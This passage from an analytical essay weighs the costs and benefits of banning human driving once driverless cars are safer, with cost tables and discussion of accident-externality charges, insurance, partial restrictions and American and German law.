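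Some people would lose the pleasure of driving, and others would be afraid. *A Future without Human Driving* (Seidman and Gaon, 2020) cites a survey by the motoring association AAA in which 71% of people said they were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. That fear may fade, as the fear of driverless lifts did. But while it lasts, the cost could be large. If fear or lost pleasure cost someone $3 a trip, two trips a day would add up to about $2,200 a year, which would cancel the whole gain in the middle estimate.

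Law professors Seidman and Gaon support gradually introducing a ban but describe a loss that is harder to price. They see the road as one of the few places where people of every age and class have to deal with each other. Letting enthusiasts use race tracks, as Bhargava and Berkey suggest, would not replace that contact. But Seidman and Gaon also mention the anger and bad behaviour that come with it, and many people would pay to avoid meeting strangers in that way.

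The next table gives example costs for someone who switches to their own driverless car. All the assumptions are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless equipment | $10,000 extra, over 13 years at 5% interest | $1,060 |
| Scrapping a working car | $10,000 of use left, spread the same way | $1,060 |
| Fear or lost pleasure | $1 a trip, two trips a day | $730 |

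A ban that forced people to scrap working cars would cost $2,850 a year for each vehicle. If people could keep their cars until the cars wore out, the cost would be $1,790.

| Case | Gain | Left over if people scrap working cars | Left over if they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $390 | −$2,460 | −$1,400 |
| Middle | $2,190 | −$660 | +$400 |
| High | $6,720 | +$3,870 | +$4,930 |

In the middle case, the costs of an immediate ban exceed its gains, while a slow ban comes out slightly ahead. The slow ban's costs would also exceed its gains if the equipment cost $14,000 instead of $10,000. But under a slow ban, people would keep dying in crashes while the old cars wear out.

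### What a ban adds to free choice

These figures compare a world where nobody has a driverless car with one where everybody does. But many people will switch without being forced to, and the deaths this prevents shouldn't count as a benefit of a ban. If machines already drove half of all miles, a ban would prevent half as many deaths, about 11,000 a year in the middle case. If they drove 90%, it would prevent about 2,200.

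The cost of a ban would shrink too, since fewer people would have to change cars. Whether the gains exceed the costs therefore depends on how the remaining drivers differ from those who have switched. Suppose switching is worth $2,200 a year, half from the driver's own safety and half from the safety of others. Drivers who weigh their own interests sensibly will switch if it costs them less than $1,100 a year.

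| Yearly cost of switching to the driver | Without a ban, the driver | Net gain from forcing a switch |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | switches | nothing |
| $1,500 | goes on driving | +$700 |
| $4,000 | goes on driving | −$1,800 |

A ban does good only when it stops people whose reasons for driving outweigh the danger to themselves but not the danger to everyone. It does harm when it stops people whose reasons outweigh even the danger to everyone, who might include those with long rural journeys or no money for another car. As driverless cars become cheaper, most people will choose to stop driving without a ban, so a ban will do less harm but also less good.

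However, people don't always weigh their own interests sensibly, as their slowness to wear seat belts showed. If people refuse driverless cars because they misjudge the danger to themselves, a ban also helps some of them, so its benefit is larger than the table shows.

A CleanTechnica opinion piece makes a stronger claim against a ban. It argues that bad drivers will happily give up driving because they often hate it and pay high insurance premiums, while automatic braking and similar aids will make the remaining decent drivers almost perfect. That would leave only deliberately dangerous drivers, who would ignore a ban.

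The first part is somewhat plausible, since frightened drivers have an obvious reason to stop driving. But drunk drivers can already call a taxi, and many drive anyway. Driver aids are also far from perfect, especially at protecting pedestrians. A car without a steering wheel would stop most drunk drivers, who aren't determined to get around a ban, though CleanTechnica may be right that determined criminals would find a way.

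### Dorf's case for a ban

The best-known attempt to weigh the gains against the costs is Dorf's column about a future in which driverless cars already dominate the roads. Dorf suggests that some people might still want to drive because they find it fun, enjoy being old-fashioned, or feel safer at the wheel even if they aren't. Dorf takes the last reason seriously because society lets people who are afraid of flying go by car, although flying is safer.

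Dorf thinks that saving tens of thousands of lives each year clearly outweighs these interests. But the law doesn't always follow a cost-benefit calculation. It allows skydiving and doesn't make everyone buy a Volvo, because it requires only that products be "safe enough". Dorf replies that this standard rises as technology improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but nobody would accept a new car without them now. The case for freedom is also weaker when the danger falls on others, and Dorf expects that a right to drive will eventually sound as implausible as a right to drive drunk.

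The number of lives saved is the weakest part of Dorf's argument. If machines were ten times safer than people, a ban would save 20,000 lives a year only while people still drove about 60% of all miles, which means driverless cars would not yet dominate. If people drove only 10% of miles, a ban would save about 3,300 lives a year. That could still justify a ban, but the balance between gains and costs is much closer than Dorf suggests.

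Dorf also asks whether machines that are ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer would justify a ban. The answer hardly depends on which figure is used, because these machines would prevent 90%, 99% and 99.9% of deaths respectively. The cost of switching matters far more, and Dorf leaves out the largest part of it, the money. The turn-signal comparison also leaves this out, since turn signals are cheap and take nothing away from the driver.

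Even a hobbyist's interest in driving, which Dorf treats most lightly, can outweigh the harm from that driving. A hobbyist who drives an old car 500 miles a year causes about $95 of extra harm in the middle case and $290 in the high case. Many owners of old cars would pay more than that to keep driving them, so a cost-benefit test would let them. Someone who drives 15,000 miles a year to work would need a much stronger reason.

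The argument about danger to others is stronger. By the earlier counts, between 22% and 66% of the people who died in 2024 were third parties, so Dorf is fair to say that "many" of the gains would go to people who didn't choose the driver.

The fear of flying is a poor comparison, though, because people who are afraid of flying can still drive. Under a ban, people who are afraid of driverless cars would have to take a train or bus, where there is one, or stay at home.

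### Who would pay

A ban could have a net benefit nationally and still ruin some households financially. The cars on sale cost $52,635 on average, according to Kirchner, and Toyota's advantage is that 11 of its models start under $35,000. A Toyota executive said many households are asking, "can I afford to replace what I'm driving?" Rubin reports that some buyers are taking out longer loans to afford a car.

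A $35,000 car bought over six years at 7% interest costs about $7,200 a year, more than three times the middle gain, even before any extra for driverless equipment. Someone with a 13-year-old car and no loan would find that far harder to pay than someone who buys a new car every few years. The official value of a statistical life is the same for everyone, so the calculation gives a poor person's safety the same weight as a rich person's. But it also gives a dollar of cost the same weight for both, which understates the burden on poorer people, for whom a dollar matters more.

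The government could compensate them, but most of the $630 billion is the value people place on avoiding death and injury, which no one can collect as money. A government could tax the savings on medical and repair bills, but it would have to find the rest of the money elsewhere. Poorer people would gain some safety without paying, especially those who walk because they can't afford a car. People who can't drive would gain from cheap driverless taxis, but those don't require a ban.

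Rural residents would face longer waits, because a taxi company has little reason to keep cars where few people live. If waiting time is valued at $20 an hour, a 20-minute wait before a 20-mile trip costs 33 cents a mile, well above the middle gain. The taxi might also have to drive a long way empty to collect the passenger. Owning a driverless car would avoid both problems, if companies sold one that worked on local roads. A rural household could therefore face higher costs than a city one for a smaller or less certain gain in safety.

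People who drive for a living would lose their jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 2.2 million drivers of heavy lorries, with typical pay of about $57,000 a year, not counting those who drive buses, taxis and delivery vans. The cost to the country as a whole is the time that drivers spend out of work and the lower pay they may get afterwards. It doesn't include the wages they earn now, because whoever stops paying them can spend the money on something else.

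If each lorry driver lost a year's pay, they would lose about $125 billion in total, a fifth of the middle estimate of one year's gain. That loss would be bearable if spread over the whole country, but it would fall on less than 1% of the population. Companies would probably replace many of these drivers even without a ban, so a ban would mainly bring the losses forward and leave drivers less time to retrain. Taeihagh and Lim (2018), in *Governing autonomous vehicles*, found that governments had paid much less attention to jobs than to safety or liability, and that only a few had begun to retrain workers.

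### When every car stops at once

On 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. Waymo suspended its service and later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind. Human drivers could steer around the stopped cars, but under a ban there would have been no human drivers on the road.

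Cars that run the same software can also all make the same mistake, as Waymo's did with school buses. A national fleet would have more than one supplier, but a supplier with a third of the market would be responsible for nearly 100 million vehicles.

In the middle case, machines driving every American mile would cause about 39 deaths a day and save about 22,300 lives a year. A fault shared by all the cars would cancel a year's gain if it made them about 50 times as deadly for 12 days, the time Waymo needed to update every car after its school-bus recall. Companies can limit such faults by sending new software to a few cars first. Faults that bad should be rare, but nobody has enough experience to say how rare.

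A fault that stopped cars without directly hurting anyone would be less serious. The American economy produces roughly $80 billion a day. If a one-day national stoppage cost half of that, the middle gain would cover about 15 stoppages a year. This ignores harm to people who couldn't reach a hospital or escape a wildfire, which could matter more than the lost output.

An attacker might cause either kind of failure deliberately. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist drove it on a highway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Connected cars with human drivers are therefore vulnerable too, but their drivers may still be able to brake, and older cars have no internet connection to attack. A ban would gradually remove both protections.

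Human drivers would have limits as a reserve in case the software fails. If people drove only 5% of miles, they couldn't replace much of the automated traffic in an emergency. If they drove only in emergencies, they would be out of practice, as Casner's pilots were when they lost the navigation computer. A city might do better to keep some buses, ambulances and trained drivers ready than to let everyone drive all year.

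### Privacy and dependence on a few companies

Driverless cars have to record their surroundings to drive, and a taxi company also knows who travelled where and when. Seidman and Gaon say that driving gives people some anonymity, though they expected it to shrink as dashboard cameras and tracking devices spread. Phones and number-plate cameras already track many drivers, but someone who wants a private trip can still leave the phone at home and drive an old car. Under a ban, that person's privacy would depend on rules about what data companies may keep and whom they may share it with.

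Taeihagh and Lim found in 2018 that most governments had avoided strict rules on driverless cars to keep from holding back the industry, although the United States had been actively introducing privacy and cybersecurity bills. Avoiding strict rules is easier to defend while the cars are optional. If the law requires people to use them, it also has to protect those who would rather not hand over a record of their travel.

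A ban would also give a few companies great power over prices. A fare rise of 19 cents a mile would mostly move money from passengers to companies, so it wouldn't change the ban's net benefit to the country much. But it could leave the average passenger worse off than before the ban, and passengers could no longer respond by driving themselves. A company could also leave a market, as General Motors did when it closed Cruise.

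Regulators would also lose some of their power. California's order barring Waymo from freeways had little effect on the public because everyone else could still use the roads. Under a ban, the same order could keep millions of people from getting to work, so officials would have a strong reason not to issue it.

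## Could prices or partial restrictions do the work of a ban?

A ban on human driving does harm when it stops people whose reasons for driving outweigh the danger they cause. Charging people to drive avoids that harm, because those people can pay and keep driving. Drivers already pay for fuel, repairs and insurance, but not for all the danger they create for others. Economists call the unpaid part the accident externality, and their standard remedy is a charge equal to it.

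### What one more driver costs other people

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2005) argue in *The Accident Externality from Driving* that even careful drivers add more crash costs than they pay for. In their example, one car runs a red light and hits another, and each needs repairs costing D. The driver who ran the light is to blame, but if either driver had taken the subway, the crash would not have happened and 2D would have been saved. The average driver pays only D. Over 70% of American crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in their simplest model an extra driver adds 0.3 × D + 0.7 × 2D, or 1.7 times what that driver pays.

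The same reasoning covers driverless cars. If someone drives into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash would not have happened without the Waymo. A strict charge would therefore apply to driverless cars too, at a much lower rate, and the difference between the two charges should influence people's choice between driving and using a driverless car.

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic used data from American states between 1987 and 1995 to estimate how much an additional driver raises other people's insurance costs. They compared each state with itself in other years, so that lasting differences in roads wouldn't distort the result, and found that insurance cost more as traffic grew denser, mostly in busy states. In California, an additional driver raised other people's insurance costs by a combined $1,725 to $3,239 a year, while the average driver there paid $744 in premiums. In North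 Dakota the figure was about $10, too small to distinguish from zero. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so the California figure would be about $3,500 to $6,600 in today's money.

A matching tax would have raised $220 billion a year nationally, or about 9 cents for each mile Americans then drove. This estimate counts only the costs insurers paid. If uninsured costs followed the same pattern, the California figure could have reached $11,000 per driver.

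Other estimates are much lower. In *Comparing Alternative Policies to Reduce Traffic Accidents*, Parry used crash data to put the average external cost at 2.2 to 6.6 cents a mile, with large differences between age groups. Saito, Kato and Shimane applied Edlin and Karaca-Mandic's method to Japan and found that an extra driver in Kyoto cost others $248 to $802 a year, although traffic there is about as dense as in California. The estimated costs per mile in the two places were much closer.

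In heavy traffic, an extra car might make other people safer. Tang and van Ommeren (2020), in *Accident Externality of Driving*, studied the charge London introduced in 2003 for driving into the city centre. Traffic fell by 9.4% and crashes by 6.0%, but deaths and serious injuries rose by 6.5%, probably because the remaining traffic moved faster. They estimate that each extra kilometre of driving there gave other people a safety benefit worth about £0.16. They warn against applying this to uncongested highways.

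The right charge also depends on the car. Lin, Tang and van Ommeren (2026), in *Electric vehicles reduce driver injury severity but increase risk*, studied more than 300,000 two-vehicle crashes in California. Being hit by an electric car raised the other driver's risk of death or serious injury by 13%, almost entirely because electric cars are heavier. They put the cost to others at about 1 cent a mile, though their per-kilometre figure works out to nearly 2 cents a mile. This part of the charge would also apply to Waymo's electric taxis.

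### How a charge compares with a ban

In the middle estimate, replacing a human driver with a machine was worth about $2,200 a year. If half of that benefit goes to other people, a charge of $1,100 a year, or about 10 cents a mile, would cover that half. Liability insurance already pays for some of the harm to others, so the charge would be lower. The table shows the three drivers discussed earlier, who would face different costs if they had to switch.

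| Yearly cost of switching | What the driver does under the charge | Net gain from the charge | Net gain from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Switches, as they would anyway | nothing | nothing |
| $1,500 | Switches | +$700 | +$700 |
| $4,000 | Pays and goes on driving | nothing | −$1,800 |
| **Total** | | **+$700** | **−$1,100** |

The charge gets the same benefit from the second driver as a ban does, but it lets the third keep driving. It should apply per mile, because a flat $1,100 would stop a hobbyist who drives 500 miles a year and adds only about $50 of danger for others. Under a per-mile charge, the hobbyist would owe about $50 a year, and a commuter who drives 15,000 miles would owe about $1,500.

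The charge should also vary with the driver. In the earlier example of nine careful drivers and one reckless one, if everyone paid a uniform charge based on the average risk, the careful drivers would pay 60% too much and the reckless one would pay less than a quarter of what they owe. This is why Edlin and Karaca-Mandic prefer a tax on insurance premiums, which already reflect a driver's record, to a tax on petrol. They thought a Californian premium tax would need to be roughly 200% to 400%.

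A charge favours people who can afford it. Someone with an old car, a long commute and little money might have a better reason to drive than a rich enthusiast but be the one who stops driving. The government could soften this by sharing the revenue equally. If the third driver's $1,100 were split three ways, each person would get about $370 whether or not they drove, so the charge would still discourage driving.

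A ban works better than a charge when nobody can measure the risk in time. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that corrective taxes fail when the harm is hard to estimate or depends on factors the state can't take into account. An insurer knows a driver's age and past crashes, but not whether the driver has been drinking tonight. If a mile driven drunk is about 20 times as deadly as a sober one, the right charge for it would rise from 10 cents to about $2. No one would be there to collect that charge, so the law forbids drunk driving instead.

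Uncertainty about the average harm, by contrast, doesn't favour a ban. If human driving turns out to do little harm to others, a ban stops many people from driving for little benefit, whereas a government can lower an excessive charge the next year.

A charge also fails when the gain comes only after the last human driver leaves. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars an hour could each save 30 seconds at a junction if the city switched off the traffic lights. If passengers' time is worth $10 an hour, the saving is worth about $83 an hour. One human driver who forces the lights back on causes the whole loss, and a fair toll would be $83. But if a hundred people drive through each hour, removing any one of them changes nothing, because the lights have to stay on for the other 99. A charge based on the delay each driver adds would be close to zero, and the lights would never go off. Closing the junction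 to human drivers would solve this, though only at that junction.

### What insurers charge for now

Most car insurance does little to discourage driving. *Per-Mile Premiums for Auto Insurance* (Edlin, 2000) argued that premiums depend only weakly on mileage, so people drive too much and crash too often. State Farm, the largest American insurer, gave a 15% discount in most states to people who expected to drive under 7,500 miles a year. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic calculated that drivers below that limit averaged 3,600 miles, 72% fewer than the 13,000 averaged by everyone else. They expected Americans to reject a new tax, so they suggested that the law could require insurers to charge by the mile instead. Most people drive less than the average, so most would pay less.

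Some insurers have begun to charge by the mile, and to charge less when the car does the driving. In January 2026, Lemonade offered Tesla owners about half off each mile driven with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's partial automation (Insurance Journal, 2026). The offer started in Arizona and Oregon, and in June Recamara (2026) reported its expansion to Colorado. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended it to older Teslas.

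The car reports to Lemonade which miles the software drove. Suppose an owner pays $40 a month plus 6 cents a mile (invented prices), or $100 for 1,000 miles. If the software drives 700 of those miles, the bill falls by $21.

The evidence behind the discount is thin. Lemonade relies on Tesla's own figures, and Tesla claims they show that miles driven with the system are twice as safe as manual ones. Those figures measure the system with a person supervising it, and people may use it mostly on easy roads. InsideEVs also objected to the policy's name, "Autonomous Car", because the system isn't autonomous. Lemonade will lose money if the discount is too generous, so the discount itself is slight evidence of safety, but a growing company may accept losses to win customers. Tesla's own insurance arm, which has the most data, is more cautious. According to Carscoops, it gives at most 10% off, and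 only to people who use the system for more than half their driving.

Other insurers are still waiting for credible data on how often automated cars crash, what causes the crashes and what repairs cost. NAMIC, a trade association of American mutual insurers, says they need it before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* (2025) explains that insurers usually predict crashes from a driver's record. A software update can change how a car drives overnight, so the car's past record may be a poor guide to its future crashes.

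Insurance is simpler for a car with no driver. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo insures its cars as a group, as a taxi company does, and treats its software as the driver. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers are starting to write policies for driverless fleets because standard policies don't suit them.

### Will insurance price people out of driving?

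Brad Templeton's *Would we ever ban human driving?* disputes the common expectation that insurers will end human driving without a ban by making it unaffordable. Templeton argues that premiums follow claims, and a person doesn't cause more claims because someone else has bought a driverless car. In 2014 Templeton put the average cost of insurance at 6 cents a mile, and expected insurance for a driverless car to cost about 1 cent while human drivers stayed at 6 or fell to about 4. Driving would then become more expensive only relative to riding in a driverless car. Someone might choose to ride for $6 rather than drive for $8, even though driving cost no more than before.

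Recent price rises offer a rough test of how much the cost of insurance deters people from driving. Using federal price data, the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) reports that American motor insurance prices rose 64% between December 2020 and December 2025, and attributes this to higher claims costs and inflation. An increase of that size would raise 6 cents a mile to about 10, or roughly $530 more a year for the average driver. Yet NAMIC (2026) told the US Senate that it expected Americans to drive more miles in 2026 than ever before. Traffic was also recovering from the pandemic, so higher prices may still have deterred some driving, but they clearly didn't make people give up driving in large numbers.

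Premiums in 2026 show no sign that human drivers are becoming uninsurable. Rates fell in many states in 2025 and then rose in half the country, according to *Car insurance rates climbing again, reversing last year's drop* (Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann, 2026). *Insurance bills are finally cooling, unless your clients are Gen Z* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the national rise had nearly stalled by October, based on bank payments data, although the relief was uneven across ages, incomes and places.

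Driverless cars could make human drivers cheaper to insure, because a machine can avoid some of the crashes that a person starts. Waymo's cars get rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. Suppose that 40% reduction held for every kind of crash between vehicles, which is a generous assumption, and that such crashes account for 7 of the 10 cents a mile that a human driver pays for insurance. That driver's insurance would fall to about 8.6 cents a mile if half of the other cars were driverless, and to 7.5 cents if 90% were.

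Several things could push the other way:

- The drivers who remain might be worse, if careful people are the first to switch.
- Driverless cars carry costly sensors, so hitting one could mean a larger claim. The insurer Progressive says that self-driving cars are unlikely to lower rates for this reason, according to NewsNation's *Self-driving cars*.
- People might take less care around machines that take more. In a theoretical model, *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) found that when better sensors became cheaper, automated cars grew more careful and human drivers less so.

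NewsNation also reports that Goldman Sachs expects insurance to fall from about 50 cents a mile in 2025 to 23 cents in 2040. At the average driver's mileage, 50 cents would be about $6,900 a year, far more than most private drivers pay, so the forecast presumably describes commercial fleets. If so, driverless taxis still cost much more to insure per mile than ordinary cars, and even the 2040 figure is far above Templeton's 1 cent.

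Templeton is probably right that the burden will be mostly relative. Even if insurance cost 8 cents a mile for a human driver and 2 cents for a machine, the gap would be about $820 a year for the average driver. That is less than half of the $1,790 it costs to switch in the earlier example, even for someone who waits until their old car wears out.

Insurance also can't replace a charge for the externality, because it pays so little when a driver kills someone. Many American states require only $25,000 of coverage for each person injured, less than 1/500 of the official value of preventing a death. Unless the law requires far more coverage, premiums will leave out most of the harm that a ban is meant to prevent.

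### Roads and districts without human drivers

Instead of relying on prices, a government could close some roads to human drivers. This would benefit third parties most in city centres, where people on foot are most exposed and Waymo's record is strongest. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, suggests starting with toll zones where driverless cars travel free, and later allowing only driverless cars in them. People could park at the edge and continue in a driverless car.

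San Francisco has tried something close to this on Market Street, its main downtown road. In January 2020 the city closed much of the street to private cars, including Uber and Lyft, but still allowed buses, bicycles, taxis and delivery vehicles. The pandemic emptied the city centre within two months, which makes the closure's effect on safety hard to judge. In August 2025 the city let Waymo pick up passengers there outside rush hour. A person could then ride down the street in a driverless taxi but couldn't drive their own car along it.

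The precedent is weaker than it sounds because premium Uber and Lyft cars with human drivers got access at the same time as Waymo, and ordinary taxis never lost it. The city was restricting private cars because they take up parking and road space, not because humans drive them.

Horses are a closer comparison. When Britain opened its first motorway in December 1958, the law banned horses from it, along with cyclists and pedestrians. Riders could use other roads, and they still can. By then, horses had mostly disappeared from everyday transport without a general ban. The R Street Institute expects human-driven cars to mostly disappear too, with some remaining in use like the horse-drawn buggies of the Amish.

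The motorway rule worked partly because the old roads remained open. Closing a freeway to human drivers would be harder on people who have no other direct route, and it would push their cars onto smaller roads, which are often more dangerous. The London charge suggests that when a restriction thins out traffic, the remaining cars may go faster and injure people more seriously. Driverless cars can be programmed to keep to the limit, so this should matter less in a district where they are the only cars.

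### Ending sales and buying back cars

A ban on selling new manually driven cars would let people keep driving the cars they already have, but it would take a long time to work. At the current scrapping rate, 63% of today's American vehicles would still be in use after ten years and 40% after twenty. In the middle case, the ban would prevent about 8,200 deaths a year after ten years and 13,400 after twenty, compared with 22,300 for a complete switch. New cars cover more miles than old ones, so the gains might come sooner.

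A ban on selling new human-driven cars might also lead people to keep their old ones longer. That would leave more cars without automatic braking on the road, at least for a while, because the ban would include the safest human-driven cars. A distant deadline gives opponents time to reverse the ban. In 2022 California decided to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, but in 2025 Congress revoked the permission the state needed.

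Buying back old cars would speed up the switch to self-driving ones and help poorer owners. In 2009, the United States' "Cash for Clunkers" programme gave owners $3,500 or $4,500 to trade in an inefficient car for a more efficient one. It took nearly 700,000 cars off the road in about a month and cost almost $3 billion. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that most of the extra buyers would have bought a car within the next year anyway.

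A driverless version would face the same problem. Paying $10,000 for a car is worthwhile in the middle case only if its owner switches nearly five years earlier than they otherwise would. Buying every American car at that price would cost $2.9 trillion. The payment would also have to be limited to driverless cars or rides, because people could otherwise spend it on another car to drive themselves.

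### Taking away the wheel in capable cars

A law could instead require people to let a car drive itself when it can. UnHerd, a British opinion site, expects restrictions to arrive this way, beginning near schools, in city centres, above a certain speed or in dangerous weather. Owners would already have paid for the equipment and wouldn't have to scrap anything. Of the invented costs used earlier, only the $730 a year for fear and lost pleasure would remain, so the middle case shows a net gain of about $1,460 a year, while the low case still shows a net loss of about $340.

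This rule punishes people for buying the safer car. Someone who likes to drive occasionally would have a reason to choose a car that can't drive itself, and would then drive all the time. The rule could also leave passengers unable to take over when the car makes a mistake, such as driving into floodwater. A stop button would work better than a steering wheel in a flood, but stopping in a fast lane can cause a crash.

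### Speed limiters

Speeding is a factor in 29% of American road deaths, or about 10,600 a year at the 2025 total. A device that kept every car to the limit would save fewer people than that, because some of those drivers were driving too fast for the conditions but within the limit, and others would have crashed anyway. But it doesn't require driverless technology, and it works on country roads.

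The European Union has required speed assistance in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system reads signs or maps and warns the driver, or reduces power, when the car goes over the limit. Drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator or turn it off for the rest of the trip. Lawmakers chose a device that reminds drivers of the limit but does not enforce it. Their choice supports Sparrow and Howard's point that drivers resent being slowed down.

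Speed limiters for a few dangerous drivers may be easier to accept. Since July 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order them for people convicted of driving over 100 mph. This targets the reckless driver in the example of ten without restricting the other nine.

### Stricter licences

Driverless taxis would make it less harsh to take away someone's licence. Templeton suggests raising the driving age to 18 or 21 and taking licences from people after their first or second crash, because they would still have a way to get around. Older people might also give up driving more willingly, and the alcohol limit could fall close to zero.

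However, revoking licences after one at-fault crash would come close to a ban. Templeton says an American drives about 600,000 miles in a lifetime, with one accident every 250,000 miles, or 2.4 accidents on average. If half are the driver's own fault and they happen at random, about 70% of people would lose their licence at some point. If licences were revoked after two such crashes, about a third would. Crashes actually cluster among bad drivers, so the true shares would be lower, but many careful people would still lose their licences through bad luck.

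The age rules have a stronger basis. Raising the driving age would target more danger than barring old drivers, because the youngest drivers run into the car ahead much more often. But if the real cause is inexperience, raising the age to 21 would only make beginners older. In places without driverless taxis, it would also leave teenagers with no way to get to work. Some people who lose their licence will drive without one.

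### Cars that let people steer but step in

A car could also leave the driving to a person and take over only to prevent a crash. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, argue that a car that can avoid a crash has an ethical duty to do so, even if there is no time to warn the driver. In 2018 they tested the idea on 24 people in a simulator. As each driver pulled out at a junction, a police car crossed at high speed, and the simulated car braked and swerved by itself. On another route, the car took a turning the driver had missed while writing a message on a phone.

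Half the drivers heard beeps and half heard a spoken explanation. Their average workload scores after the emergency were nearly the same, at 39.0 and 37.8 out of 100. The drivers came from the engineering company Bosch and a university, and all but one said they were keen on technology, so the test is weak evidence of how the public would react to losing control for a moment.

Automatic braking is already a weak version of this guardian system, though it prevents few serious crashes with pedestrians. Better sensors should help, but a guardian that acts only at the last moment can't undo a driver's bad choice of speed. A guardian that also set the speed would save more lives and leave the driver with less to do. It would preserve the pleasure of driving, but it would save little money because it would need nearly all the equipment of a driverless car.

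### Driving for fun

Müller and Gogoll want any ban to include a compromise that lets enthusiasts keep driving. Their hand-grenade example implies that enthusiasts must either remove the extra danger or compensate the people who face it. A good enough guardian system would remove the extra danger. A charge whose proceeds were paid out to everyone would provide some compensation, but it couldn't compensate a pedestrian who was killed.

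Private tracks pass the test more easily because the only people in danger chose to be there. The Nürburgring in Germany shows that this can work on a large scale. On many days its old circuit, about 13 miles long, opens to the public as a one-way toll road, where people pay by the lap to drive their own cars. A few scenic roads could operate the same way at weekends, closed to walkers and cyclists while people drive.

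Templeton would be content with something like this. He doesn't want to drive on city streets, but he still enjoys mountain and coastal roads and the occasional track. Tracks would not help people who must drive to get to work. They would need an affordable driverless service before any of these restrictions applied to them.

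## Would the law and the public allow a ban?

Closing even one junction to human drivers requires a law, and a ban on all human driving would have to survive a court challenge. American judges would probably uphold a full ban, but German judges might not. Lawmakers are a bigger obstacle than the courts. Most are still arguing about whether a driverless car should have a person on board, and their voters trust human drivers far more than machines.

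### A licensed privilege

In *Hendrick v. Maryland* (1915), the US Supreme Court let Maryland demand registration and licences even from visiting motorists, because cars brought "constant and serious dangers to the public". Since then, American courts have treated driving as a privilege that the state grants.

The law still limits how the state can take away a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia moved to suspend an uninsured clergyman's licence after a five-year-old on a bicycle rode into the side of his car. The state did not consider whether the crash was his fault. The clergyman's work took him around rural Georgia, and the Supreme Court required a hearing before the suspension because people may need a licence to earn a living. But *Bell* protects drivers whom officials single out, so a legislature that ended licences for everyone would not owe each driver a hearing.

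Americans also have a constitutional right to travel. As the Supreme Court described it in *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), people may enter and leave any state, visit it without hostile treatment, and settle there with the same rights as other residents. The right doesn't guarantee any particular means of transport. In *Miller v. Reed* (1999), a Californian couldn't renew his licence because he refused to give his Social Security number. A federal appeals court ruled that he had lost only one way of travelling, "in a car driven by himself". He could still take public transport or ride with a licensed driver.

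A ban would probably not violate the right to travel, because people could still travel as passengers in driverless cars. Courts don't treat driving as a fundamental right, so a government would only have to show a rational link between the ban and a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deaths. Waymo's record would easily establish that link for city streets. A ban would be most open to challenge in a rural county with no buses or driverless taxis, where a person who couldn't drive would have no way to leave. The moral argument for a ban is also weakest there.

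Owners might demand compensation for cars they could no longer drive on public roads. They would probably lose if they could still sell the cars or drive them on private land. Kansas made Peter Mugler's brewery nearly worthless when it banned alcohol, and in 1887 the Supreme Court ruled that the state owed him nothing. But the government must pay if it takes the property itself, as the Court held in 2015 about raisins that a federal programme took from growers. A law that made people hand over their cars would therefore cost the government far more than one that kept the cars off the road.

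States issue driving licences, so a national ban would probably need their help. Congress could threaten to withhold highway money, which is how it got the states to raise the drinking age to 21.

### Germany's duty to protect life

Germany's constitution gives drivers stronger grounds to oppose a ban. Udo Di Fabio, a judge on the country's Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2011, chaired the government's ethics committee on automated driving. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* reports an interview with Volkswagen in which he said the state must promote new technology if it leads to significantly fewer accidents. But he said the state must not force citizens to trust an automated system, and that people "should be able to decide whether to surrender the steering wheel or not".

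The committee took the same position in its 2017 guidelines. It wrote that the state may have an ethical duty to introduce automated driving if that reduces harm, but it called a legal obligation to use the technology "ethically questionable" if the obligation makes people submit to the technology's demands.

Both halves of this view have a basis in Article 2 of the constitution. The article protects the free development of one's personality, which the Constitutional Court has interpreted since 1957 to cover almost anything a person chooses to do. In 1989 the court decided that this included riding a horse in the woods. It still upheld a law that kept riders to marked paths, because the state may place proportionate limits on such freedoms. Article 2 also protects life, and the court has held since the 1970s that the state must defend it against dangers from other people.

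A CleanTechnica journalist, who says she is not a lawyer, suggests that Article 11, which lets Germans move freely around the country, might include a right to drive. That seems a weaker basis for such a right, because under a ban people could still go anywhere as passengers.

A court would probably decide a challenge to a ban on proportionality, asking whether the ban prevented deaths, whether a milder rule would work as well, and whether the loss of freedom was too great for the gain. The second test would be hard to pass if speed limiters, or cars that intervene to prevent a crash, could save nearly as many lives. The government's duty to protect life is unlikely to require a ban, because courts leave it wide discretion over how to meet that duty. Germany, for example, still has no speed limit on long stretches of motorway.

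Di Fabio was speaking in an interview with a carmaker, not issuing a ruling. When asked whether insurers might make human driving unaffordable, he said this was possible and that society would have to decide whether driving is a basic right worth defending.

### Could a driver be sued for taking the wheel?

Judges might discourage human driving before any legislature does. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and one well-known American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. For someone in a car that can drive itself, the precaution would be letting the car drive.

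On the earlier figures, an average sober driver on a ten-mile trip adds about a 1 in 15 million chance of a death compared with a machine. At $14.2 million a death, doubled to allow for injuries, that risk is worth about $1.90. Third parties bear between 22% and 66% of it, or roughly $0.40 to $1.25. Someone who finds driving a chore would fail Hand's test on that trip, but an enthusiast who would pay $5 for the pleasure of driving would pass.

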